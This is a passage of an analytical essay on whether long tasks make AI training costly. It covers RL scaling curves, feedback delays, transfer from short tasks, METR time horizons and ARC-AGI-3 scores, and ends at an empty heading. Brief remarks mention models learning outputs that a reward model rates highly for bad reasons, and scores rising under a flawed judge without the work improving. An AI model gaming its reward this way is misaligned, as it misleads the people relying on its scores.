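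Epoch AI agreed with Ord that if a model can already solve a task by thinking for longer, more inference is often the cheaper way to improve. But reinforcement learning can also let a model solve tasks that it couldn't have solved before with any amount of extra thinking. Epoch AI also expected inference costs to be less of a burden than Ord did, because the price of reaching a fixed level of ability was falling roughly five- to tenfold a year.

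Sparse feedback alone can't explain the slope Ord measured. If the model learned 10,000 times less from each unit of reinforcement learning than from each unit of pretraining, the whole curve would move to the right on a logarithmic chart but stay just as steep. The curve would be flatter only if learning became less efficient as training went on.

Longer attempts are one possible reason. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that an attempt ends when the model stops writing, so developers don't set its length in advance. If attempts lengthen in proportion to the number of updates so far, total compute grows with the square of the number of updates, and 100 times more compute allows only ten times more updates. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of updates, this halves the slope of accuracy against the logarithm of compute. Developers can reduce this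 part of the inefficiency by limiting length, for example by penalising long answers.

### What the measured curves show

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) measuring how performance rises during reinforcement learning. For a fixed model and set of problems, they found that an S-shaped curve fitted well:

share of the possible gain achieved = 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

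C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, B sets the steepness, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. In the longest run, a model with eight billion parameters trained for 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 updates. A curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted the second half closely.

In one comparison, B was about 2 for the paper's own recipe and 1.77 for another. Going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain therefore takes about four times as much compute with the first recipe and five times as much with the second. These figures measure something different from Ord's much larger 10,000. Four times the compute takes a run most of the way to its own ceiling, after which more training on the same problems achieves little. To go further, developers have to raise the ceiling with a better model, better problems or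 a better method.

Some of these improvements have nothing to do with feedback. More precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one test. A larger model overtook the eight-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

Khatri and colleagues also raised the limit on how much the model could write from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000. The model learned more slowly at first, because each token brought less feedback, but ended up with a higher pass rate, because longer attempts let it solve more problems. This is probably the cleanest test of length in these experiments, but it doesn't isolate the effect of delay, because a higher limit also gives the model more time to think.

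Later studies have mostly confirmed the shape of the curve over short ranges. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted curves to the first 200 updates of a 14-billion-parameter model learning maths and programming, and extended them to update 350. Khatri and colleagues had extrapolated over a doubling of compute. Both ranges are far too short to test a prediction over a factor of a million.

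Experiments suggest that how much long tasks hurt training depends on how good the model already is. *Long-MDR* (2026) trained search agents that could use tools for up to 75 rounds. Early in training, the extra rounds mostly made failed attempts longer. One run with a limit of 75 rounds from the start at first scored about the same as a run with a limit of 25, then got worse with further training. That run used distillation, which gives feedback on every token, so long attempts can waste training even when feedback is dense.

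*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, concludes that there is no "universal horizon-only multiplier", a single number that would describe the effect of length. The noise in an update depends on how many decisions one final score has to judge, but also on how those decisions are related, what the algorithm compares the score with, and which attempts the model happens to make. The survey also reports a case in which agents with sparse feedback ended up repeating safe actions.

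### Computing cost and waiting time

Long tasks with sparse feedback cost computing power, which Cotra's formula counts, and calendar time, which it leaves out.

A rough calculation shows how much computation long tasks might need. If each of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts had taken a million tokens, the model would have written 5.3 trillion tokens. Ord puts the text used to train GPT-4 at about ten trillion. He guesses that a million tokens corresponds to a task of about an hour and a half, so a month's work of 160 hours might take around 107 million. The same number of attempts would then take nearly 60 times as many tokens as GPT-4's pretraining did. That is a lot of computation, but far less than the ratio of millions in the bit count might suggest. The calculation assumes that longer tasks need no more attempts, as in the linear rule, and that the model starts with a reasonable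 pass rate.

Waiting for feedback limits training in a different way, because each update changes the model and the next update needs attempts by the changed model. If every attempt takes a week to judge, a training run can make only about 52 successive updates a year, however many chips the developer owns. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training took 10,400 updates, according to Thinking Machines Lab. The next table compares that number with the 350 updates in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*.

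| Wait for each update | 350 updates | 10,400 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2.4 days | 72 days |
| 1 hour | 15 days | 1.2 years |
| 12 hours | 6 months | 14 years |
| 1 week | 6.7 years | 200 years |

Developers already run into this limit. *KLong* (2026) reports that its tasks can take an agent more than 12 hours, which makes reinforcement learning on whole tasks infeasible. Its model was first trained with a shorter time limit, which was then raised in stages.

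More hardware helps a little by allowing more attempts per update, which makes each update more reliable. But Cheng and colleagues found that attempts made in parallel can't fully replace successive updates. The best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. On their easier problems, 2,048 attempts did no better than 512.

A developer could also start new attempts every day without waiting for the old ones to finish. After the first week, results would arrive daily, but each would come from a week-old version of the model. Khatri and colleagues got their best results when they let training run up to eight updates ahead of the model making the attempts. If that also worked with week-long delays, a year would allow about 400 updates instead of 52, and 10,400 updates would take 25 years. Earlier game-playing agents could learn from much older experience,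 but *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* describes language models as far more sensitive to its age.

Whether a task can be sped up depends on what makes it slow. Faster chips shorten tasks where the model's own reasoning takes most of the time, as in maths, programming and formal proofs. Developers can also divide a large set of software tests among many machines. Computer games and simulated robots can run faster than real time, though a robot trained this way learns only what the simulator simulates accurately. Machine learning research can be sped up only partly, because more chips shorten an experiment that trains a model only up to a point.

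More computing power can't make cells divide faster or reveal a patient's five-year survival in less than five years. It also can't shorten the wait to find out whether a new employee does the job well, whether customers stay or whether a building material lasts. Old records can provide some outcomes immediately, but only for choices people have already made.

How much sparse feedback slows training depends on how many updates a skill needs. If a pretrained model could learn a job in ten updates, training it with weekly feedback would take only ten weeks. Models have improved that quickly on tasks close to what they could already do, but nobody has shown that they can do the same on work whose results take months to appear.

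## Can long tasks be learned mostly from short ones?

Developers can't speed up a month-long trial of a new skill, but they may be able to teach most of the skill without running one. Cotra listed several ways to do this in her 2020 report and expected developers to combine them. They might start with work whose results come within hours or days, and rely where possible on skills carried over from five-minute tasks. A few long examples could teach some of what was missing, and human feedback or splitting up the task might help with the rest. Most of these methods replace the final outcome with a signal that arrives sooner, so they fail when that signal predicts the outcome poorly.

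### Predicting and copying people

Records of what people have done are the most plentiful source of early feedback. A model that learns to predict what an experienced insurance adjuster writes gets feedback on every word. The adjuster may have needed years to learn which claims end up in court, but those years passed before the model's training began.

Cotra's example is a customer-service agent that learns from general text, then call transcripts, and finally ratings by customers or supervisors. Calls often last a few minutes, but she expected the effective horizon to be even shorter. Much of the training would go towards learning to write sensible English, and the right reply often depends only on what the customer has just said.

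Imitation also accounted for about 85% of the total gain on one of the long agent tasks in *KLong*, though that task may not be typical. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example runs, raised the score from 1.89 to 68.22. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 68.40, 73.78 and 80.09 with successive time limits of two, four and six hours.

A model that copies the adjuster will copy her misjudgements too. It may also make mistakes she never made, and her files won't show how to recover from them. There are also no examples to copy for work that nobody has done yet.

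Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and deep learning, objects more broadly to the use of horizon length in Cotra's forecast. He considers two things it might stand for, sparse reward and meta-learning. He says sparse reward limits neither brains nor advanced networks, because both learn from denser signals, such as predicting their own input. If meta-learning makes training expensive, he argues, developers won't use it, so it can't slow progress. He adds that if horizon length mattered, research on scaling laws would already have shown it.

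His first point fits models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained mostly on next-token prediction. But a model can learn from dense prediction only what the data contains. An animal can learn how objects move by predicting what it will see next, whereas the result of a new investment is a single fact that arrives years later. The point about meta-learning holds only if a transformative system can do without the ability in question, which Cotra's original argument denied. On scaling laws, Hilton and colleagues did find that the horizon had an effect in their experiment with digits, though the task was artificial.

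### Judging steps before the outcome is known

People can often tell whether a step is good long before the task ends. Cotra compares this with raising small children, who mostly want immediate approval, but adults can approve of homework and tooth-brushing, whose benefits come much later.

Developers can train a second network, called a reward model, to predict people's ratings, so that a person doesn't have to judge every step. If a network needs far fewer parameters to recognise good work than to do it, a modest number of ratings is enough to train the reward model, which can then score millions of steps.

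The scores are only as good as the judgement they are based on. A supervisor can spot a rude email immediately but may be unable to tell which of two research projects will succeed. The model in training may also learn to produce outputs that the reward model rates highly for bad reasons.

Another option is to learn from finished attempts how promising each intermediate situation is. In Go, a network can estimate the chance of winning, V, from the position on the board. The feedback on a move is then

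V(position after the move) − V(position before it)

If the estimated chance of winning falls from 52% to 45% after a move, the move seems to have been a mistake, and the learner can tell perhaps a hundred moves before the game ends. But the network needs results from many complete games before it can make such estimates. A computer can play millions of games of Go against itself, while nobody can start a million companies to see which early decisions led to success. Errors in the estimates can also accumulate over a long task, as Park, Frans and colleagues found with their simulated robots.

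A developer can sometimes train a model for a long task while ignoring the distant future. According to Cotra, OpenAI's Dota agent played strongly with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game takes about twenty, because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy. This works only if short-term skill can compensate for weak planning. In running a company, for example, writing polite emails doesn't make up for choosing a hopeless product.

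*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, finds that training is moving from sparse feedback on outcomes towards feedback on individual steps. It also warns that the signals used for training and evaluation may share biases. If the same flawed judge supplies both, a model's score can rise without its work improving.

### Splitting up the task

Cotra points out that people can often explain a big decision as a series of short thoughts. An owner might sell her company because the offer is good, and think it good because the company would need many more customers to be worth that much. A model could learn to make such decisions as follows:

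1. Developers train the model on short steps of reasoning.
2. The model combines many of these steps into one slow decision.
3. Developers train the model to reach the same decision directly.
4. The improved model repeats the process and can now reason further in the same number of steps.

DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero used essentially this method. It searched through many possible continuations to find a strong move, then trained its network to suggest that move without the search. It also learned from the results of its games, which could correct mistakes in the search. If nothing corrects mistakes in the slow decision in step 2, step 3 trains the model to repeat them. The method also requires a task that divides into steps, and some judgments may not. For example, an experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse without being able to explain how they know.

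Language models already do long tasks partly by stringing together short pieces of reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested them without a chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Models such as GPT-5.5 could correctly answer half of the questions that take people about three minutes. The length of the questions models can answer this way has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Models that can write out their reasoning and use tools can do tasks that take people hours. This comparison is rough because the test questions differ.

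### How reliability compounds

A model that gets each step right with probability p, and can't recover from mistakes, completes n steps with probability pⁿ if its mistakes are independent. It therefore succeeds half the time at a length of

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

The table also gives the lengths for higher success rates.

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
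|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Making errors ten times rarer lets the model do tasks about ten times as long. In principle, a developer could extend the tasks a model can do from 69 steps to 693 by training it on single steps, without ever running a long task.

Training on single steps may still take a lot of compute. When a model makes a mistake once in 1,000 steps instead of once in 100, it takes ten times as many steps to find each mistake to learn from. If each tenfold cut in errors requires ten times as much training, the training needed still grows in proportion to the length of the task, as the linear rule predicts. Training on single steps requires less than the rule predicts only if a tenfold cut in errors takes less than ten times as much training.

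Errors often aren't independent either. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model saw a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All except the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would not have happened until turn 69.

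Longer inputs caused some of the decline. To look for another cause, the researchers replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers they inserted, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models that reason before each answer did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Reasoning also helped when models had to add many numbers in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Without written reasoning, none of the large models tested managed more than six. If GPT-5's mistakes were independent, it made about one in every 10,000 steps. But Sinha and colleagues caution that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for doing long real-world tasks. They also tested models that were already trained, so their results don't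 show how far training on short tasks would carry over to long ones.

In other cases the formula is too pessimistic, because a model that notices its mistakes can go back and fix them. Failures may also be concentrated in a few kinds of step. Suppose a model always fails at one kind in a hundred and never at the others. It can do 99% of tasks that repeat a single kind of step, however long they are. But it fails at about half of tasks made up of 69 randomly chosen kinds of step, and trying again doesn't help.

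### Training on short tasks and testing on long ones

Cotra expected some skills learned on short tasks to carry over by themselves to longer ones. For example, a large model that practises arithmetic with more and more digits may eventually learn the rules and be able to add numbers of any length.

*h1* tested this with school-level word problems, linked so that the answer to one became a number in the next. The model was rewarded only for a correct final answer. One copy, with three billion parameters, trained first on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. Other copies trained with the same amount of compute, but only on single problems or only on chains of five. The next table gives their accuracy on chains of different lengths.

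| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 5 problems | 8 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 3.6% | 0% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 1.5% | 0% |
| One to five in stages | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 9.8% | 2.2% |

If errors had been independent, the untrained model would have solved 69% of the two-problem chains. It solved only 35%, so the chains evidently required something beyond solving each problem, such as keeping track of earlier answers. Practice on single problems hardly improved the model's score on these chains, but training in stages did, and some of the improvement carried over to chains of eight, which it had not seen in training. Training in stages also raised the model's accuracy on a much harder maths competition from 5.1% to 10.5%.

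Long examples are often expensive to collect, so the researchers also tried using fewer of them and more short ones. When they shifted the mix slightly towards short examples, the model did as well as before but needed more training compute. A developer may therefore be able to spend less on long examples by spending more on compute.

Other experiments show that little may carry over from short tasks alone. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a small model learned four-step workflows perfectly but completed only 5 of 20 workflows with eight steps and none of 20 with sixteen. A constant, independent chance of error at each step can't explain this, because a model that completes a quarter of eight-step workflows would then complete only half of four-step ones. The same kind of model completed all 20 eight-step workflows after training on that length,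 and 17 of 20 sixteen-step workflows after training on sixteen-step ones.

Learning to combine two skills seems to be especially important. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on separate maths skills. The models were often over 69% accurate on each skill, but in almost all cases they failed at problems that required combining two skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks worked better, because it also improved the individual skills.

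Once a model has seen a few combinations of skills, it can often extend them to longer ones. *Select and Improve* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on problems with three to five linked parts. The models improved substantially if they had seen worked examples with two parts, but not at all if they had seen only single parts. The paper notes that an earlier study did get models to combine skills without such examples, so the result may depend on the setting. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems raised accuracy on three linked problems from 40% to 69% for a model with four billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion.

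The shape of a problem matters as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on puzzles where the goal is to make a target number from several given numbers. The models later solved puzzles with more numbers and used structures they hadn't practised. But they stayed weaker at some lopsided structures than at others of the same depth.

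These results suggest that training examples need to be long enough to teach the skill of linking steps, and that such examples may be far shorter than the whole task. But the successful extensions were small, such as from two parts to three or from five to eight. Going from one-hour tasks to one-year tasks would multiply the length by about 2,000, counting only working hours.

### What METR's measurements imply

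The best evidence about much longer tasks comes from METR. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR has each model attempt every task about eight times and measures how long the same tasks take people. As METR explains, it then fits a curve to each model's results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

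METR (2026) put h at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, h was 11 hours and 59 minutes, about 200 times as long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so they can't show how much longer h is for later models.

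If Cotra's effective horizon had also grown 200-fold, the linear rule would have required 200 times as much effective compute for that reason alone. That is about sixfold growth a year over just under three years. Effective compute grew faster than that, at 10.7-fold a year by the figures in Scott Alexander's review. But METR also reported that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, which is about 17-fold growth a year. Effective compute grew too slowly to match that rate unless something else in Cotra's formula had shrunk.

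METR's results therefore neither confirm nor refute the rule. A deeper problem with the comparison is that METR's horizon measures how long a task takes a human. As METR stresses, the model's own attempt is usually much shorter. Developers of the leading models also don't publish how much compute they use for training or what share of it goes to long tasks, which might be very small.

The measurements are least certain for the longest tasks. METR has about 230 tasks, and none takes a person more than 30 hours. Nobody has completed most of the longer ones under timed conditions, so METR's researchers estimate how long they would take. Such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length about 80% of the time. Using only tasks that METR hasn't made public reduces the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 to 7 hours and 11 minutes. That is still more than 120 times GPT-4's figure, so a large rise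 is much more certain than its exact size.

The curve also shows that errors don't compound at a constant rate. If they did, Claude Opus 4.6 would succeed at 80% of tasks nearly four hours long, but METR's fit puts the length for 80% success at a little over one hour. Part of the difference comes from occasional failures at very easy tasks, which flatten the curve. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the length for 50% success fell to nine hours and the length for 80% success rose to just over two. The ratio between those lengths is closer to what a constant error rate would produce.

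How long a task takes people is also a weaker measure of its difficulty for AI in some fields than in others. METR found similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, partly because the models were poor at interpreting images. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes.

### Does ease of checking matter more than length?

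Software may be unusual because a model can check much of its own work. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, looks at software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He estimated that by March 2026, public models could do about half of such tasks at a length somewhere between a month and several years of human work, if given a budget close to what that work would cost. This length, called the 50% horizon, is roughly 20 times the one on METR's tasks, though he had expected it to be only about four times as long. He thought the length at which models succeed 90% of the time was much shorter.

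A model working on such a task can write a set of tests, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat. Under the compounding formula, a model that gets 99% of steps right and has no way to check them has a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task. If tests catch 95% of its mistakes and it redoes those steps, only about one in 2,000 finished steps is still wrong, and it has the same chance of finishing a task of about 1,370 steps. That task is 20 times as long, though the model's skill at each step hasn't changed.

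Easy checks also help during training, because developers can use them to reward correct work automatically. Greenblatt compares tasks that models can check themselves, tasks that only developers can readily check, and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. Performance seems to fall much more from the first group to the second than from the second to the third. This suggests that feedback while the model is working may matter even more than easy scoring in training.

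His own experiments partly support this view but also show its limits. He had models work with little supervision on two software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years. The models completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. On an AI research task that was also easy to check, they made between a few days' and just over a week's worth of progress. That task involved improving something already well optimised, and the models were bad at finding promising ideas. Easy checking can therefore make a long task manageable, but models still have to come up with good ideas.

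This evidence comes from one researcher's work on a few tasks, and he doesn't say what the software projects were. He spent an hour or two writing guidance for the projects and occasionally had to remind the models of their priorities. The two kinds of task differed in more than their need for new ideas, so his results can't separate the effects of checking, originality and length.

Even so, they suggest that models can do tasks much longer than any they trained on. Redwood Research thinks it is generally impractical to run reinforcement learning with as many resources as models use on their largest tasks. A model that does months of software work therefore probably learned to do it mostly from shorter attempts, and it can use tests to correct itself along the way. Greenblatt thinks judgement in less clear-cut cases is improving considerably more slowly. He suspects that this judgement comes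 mainly from pretraining or from reinforcement learning in the same field, so progress on software may not help much with work that takes years to check.

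## How well do current systems learn unfamiliar tasks?

Practice on software or mathematics is of limited use when a task is new to everyone who trained the model. The model then has to learn on the spot, from what it reads and the results of what it tries. Some researchers have produced systems that can do this by training agents specifically to adapt. Others trained language models to predict text and found that the models could also learn from text they were given.

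### Agents trained to adapt

In 2016, Duan and colleagues deliberately trained a maze agent to learn how to learn. Hoppmann and Scholz describe its training as combining fast learning within each maze with a slow change to the weights after every K attempts.

The number of attempts limits what such an agent can learn. Suppose it knows a route of 50 steps, and there is a 20% chance that an unexplored corridor would save 20 steps on every later attempt. Exploring the corridor takes 10 extra steps. The expected saving is 4 steps per later attempt, so exploring is worthwhile only if at least three attempts remain. An agent trained with K = 2 has at most one attempt left after exploring, so its training doesn't reward this kind of exploration.

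DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), also learned at two speeds, but it trained on a vast and far more varied set of tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. It trained by reinforcement learning, and an automated curriculum kept choosing tasks at the edge of its ability. Its memory used attention, the mechanism that lets language models look back over their input.

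The researchers then wrote 30 new tasks by hand and gave the agent and human players several tries at each. On most tasks both improved from one trial to the next. The agent's scores rose at least as steeply as people's, especially over the first few trials. One version of the comparison divides each score by the best score for that type of player, human or agent, so it shows how fast each improved but not which played better. All the tasks were set in the same simulated world where the agent had already practised on an enormous scale.

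### How predicting text produces a learner

GPT-3's in-context learning, by contrast, was a by-product of next-token prediction, partly because training text is so varied. A recipe, a court judgment and a table of football results each follow their own pattern, and a model predicts better if it can work out the pattern from the first few lines, so each document is in effect a small new task. The loss on the thousandth token partly measures how well the model has used the 999 before it, so next-token prediction amounts to meta-learning with feedback at every token.

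Researchers have several accounts of what happens inside the model. One is that it mostly recognises which of many familiar tasks it is looking at:

P(next token) = Σₖ P(next token | task k, text so far) × P(task k | text so far)

Suppose a model's input pairs France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo. The list could be of capitals or of largest cities. If lists of capitals are three times as common, the odds are 3 to 1 in favor of capitals. The next pair, Turkey and Ankara, fits only capitals. If one entry in a hundred is a mistake, the odds rise to about 300 to 1, and the model should complete "Brazil" with Brasília rather than São Paulo. It has inferred the task from the examples, but it already knew the capitals. Cotra's doubts about GPT-3 fit this account well, since a person could do most of GPT-3's tasks from the description alone.

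Another account is based on a mechanism inside the network that researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, identified and called an induction head. In its simplest form, an induction head finds the last place where the current token appeared and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next. If a story has mentioned a Captain Vorrel, the model learns from the input, in this very simple way, to predict "Vorrel" the next time "Captain" appears, even if that name never appeared in training.

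A third account is that the network runs a learning algorithm of its own. The evidence comes mostly from small networks trained on artificial sequences. Each sequence lists points on a straight line, and the network has to predict the next point. Every sequence uses a new line, so the network can lower its loss only by estimating the line from the points it has just read. Researchers have shown that the layers of such a network can do this in steps that resemble gradient descent, while the weights stay fixed.

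A large model may do all of these things, but the accounts suggest different limits. Recognition fails on a task unlike anything in the training text, while an internal learning algorithm could handle new tasks of the same general kind as those that shaped it. On any of the accounts, a model's ability to learn depends on the kinds of learning it practiced in training. It gets a great deal of practice at learning from a page of text, but probably very little at learning from months of work, because few texts follow one person through six months of mastering a trade.

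Language models became better at learning unfamiliar tasks when they began to reason in writing before answering. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes puzzles and games that test how efficiently people and machines learn new things. In its first set, ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other, which takes a person about 30 seconds. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that language models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 were the first to make real progress on them.

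### What Cotra expected a video game to cost

In 2020, Cotra estimated what it would take to train a model that could master a new video game as quickly as a person. She knew of no strong demonstration of meta-learning for anything that takes a person several minutes to learn. If her hypothesis about long horizons was right, this was because the models had been too small, their trials too short, or both.

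She put these values into her formula for training compute:

- An effective horizon of one subjective hour, or 3,600 seconds.
- 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, which puts the model somewhere between a bee and a mouse. She equates the mouse brain's 10¹² or so synapses with 10¹² FLOP per second.
- 3 × 10⁹ parameters.

With her scaling constants, the calculation is

data points = 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁰

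training compute = 3,600 × 10¹¹ × 6.5 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, this costs about $230 million, which she rounds to $200 million. (The formula printed in her report uses 10¹¹ for the number of parameters, which would give 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a cost of almost $4 billion, so her result must come from 3 × 10⁹ parameters.) Given the price, she didn't find it surprising that nobody had done this, since a model that is good at learning video games isn't worth much.

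The estimate depends heavily on its guesses about model size and horizon length. A model ten times larger, about the size of a mouse brain, would cost 63 times as much, or roughly $15 billion. At the original model size, a one-minute horizon would cut the cost to about $4 million. Cotra also assumed that training data would not be a bottleneck, but 65 billion data points of an hour each come to more than seven million years of play, and the games would have to differ enough that the model couldn't memorise them. No collection of real games is that large, so a developer would need software that generates new ones, as DeepMind had for its Adaptive Agent.

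At the growth rate in Scott Alexander's review, effective compute passed 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about 2022, so the estimate implied that a large developer could have afforded to train such a model by then. The Adaptive Agent appeared in January 2023 and did something similar inside its own simulated world, which mildly supports the estimate. A test on unfamiliar games made by other people came three years later.

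### How ARC-AGI-3 measures learning

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, is a collection of small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It gets no instructions, so it has to work out what the keys do, which object it controls and how to win. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and things that pursue goals. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

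The score depends on how many actions a player needs, so it counts experience and ignores thinking time. If a person's baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a, the level score is

S = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%

A model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline to finish a level scores 25% on it, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores, in which the second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. In a game with five levels, a model that matches the human baseline on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. A model that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as the baseline on each scores 25%.

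To keep costs down, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human median on any level. By then the level itself is worth at most about 4%, so *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible. This seems to understate the effect, because a slow start on one level also keeps the model from reaching later levels, which are worth more.

The human baseline comes from 486 members of the public, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions taken, counting only the people who completed it.

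The foundation kept a game if at least two of the ten people finished it. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that every game is solvable, but an ordinary person would fail some of them. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from the play records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the 25 public games. The 55 games used to test commercial models are harder for both people and AI.

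### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

At release, the best model scored 0.50%, about what a model would get by completing only the first level, at the human baseline, in one game out of thirteen. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported even lower scores for the next models. Scores then rose quickly. The table shows results with the foundation's own harness, the software that connects a model to the game.

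| Tested in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Some of the early failures came mostly from the test harness, not from the models' ability to learn. OpenAI found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work the game out again each time. It could still see its past moves and its short notes on them, but even these disappeared once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about 42 frames at most.

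OpenAI changed both settings for GPT-5.6 Sol. It kept the model's reasoning and, when the record grew too long, had the model summarise it (which developers call compaction) instead of cutting off the beginning. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much. The weights were the same in both runs, so the whole improvement came from letting the model keep what it had worked out.

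GPT-6 Astra gained in the same way. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% with a second harness that uses OpenAI's own context management. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the second harness, well above its best result in the first. TNW also warns against comparing the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as many reports did, because the two scores come from different harnesses.

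François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, objected to harnesses made for the benchmark but considered general settings fair if every customer could use them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That seems right for a test of learning, since a person who forgot every conclusion after each move would also do badly. The standard harness is still better for comparing models from different companies.

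In the second harness, at its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have understood a game's rules, although ARC Prize had expected them to need far more exploration than people even after they could finish the games. Astra kept notes on each game in its own compact shorthand, recording the positions of objects, the effects of controls and the moves it planned.

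Astra was much less efficient by other measures. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the human testers earned about $13 for each game they attempted, before small bonuses. Astra needed less experience than a person but used a great deal of computing to learn so much from it.

A later result comes from the foundation's public competition, in which a system must play hidden games on a single graphics processor, within nine hours and without internet access. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports a score of 16.53 for a system built around an open-weight language model, compared with 1.21 for the first milestone winner. In this system, a conventional program turns each frame into a list of objects and spatial relations before the model receives it.

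Banwait argues that models fail at these games mainly because they can't read a grid written out as numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 200 to 300 actions on the opening level of a public game without finishing it. Given an image of the same board, it needed 12 to 24 actions, and with a breakdown of the scene and the ability to run code, it needed six. But he ran only one trial, on one level. His comparison with the milestone winner is also confounded, since the paper's table lists a newer language model for his system.

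*ARC-AGI-3* comes to the opposite conclusion about perception, that models can read the frames well enough but lack a strategy. Its evidence is that Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game when researchers at Duke University gave it a special harness, but stayed at 0% on another game. However, the harness let the model run code on its past observations, which may also have helped it read them. Neither result settles how much of the early failure was due to poor perception.

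### What this means for the estimate

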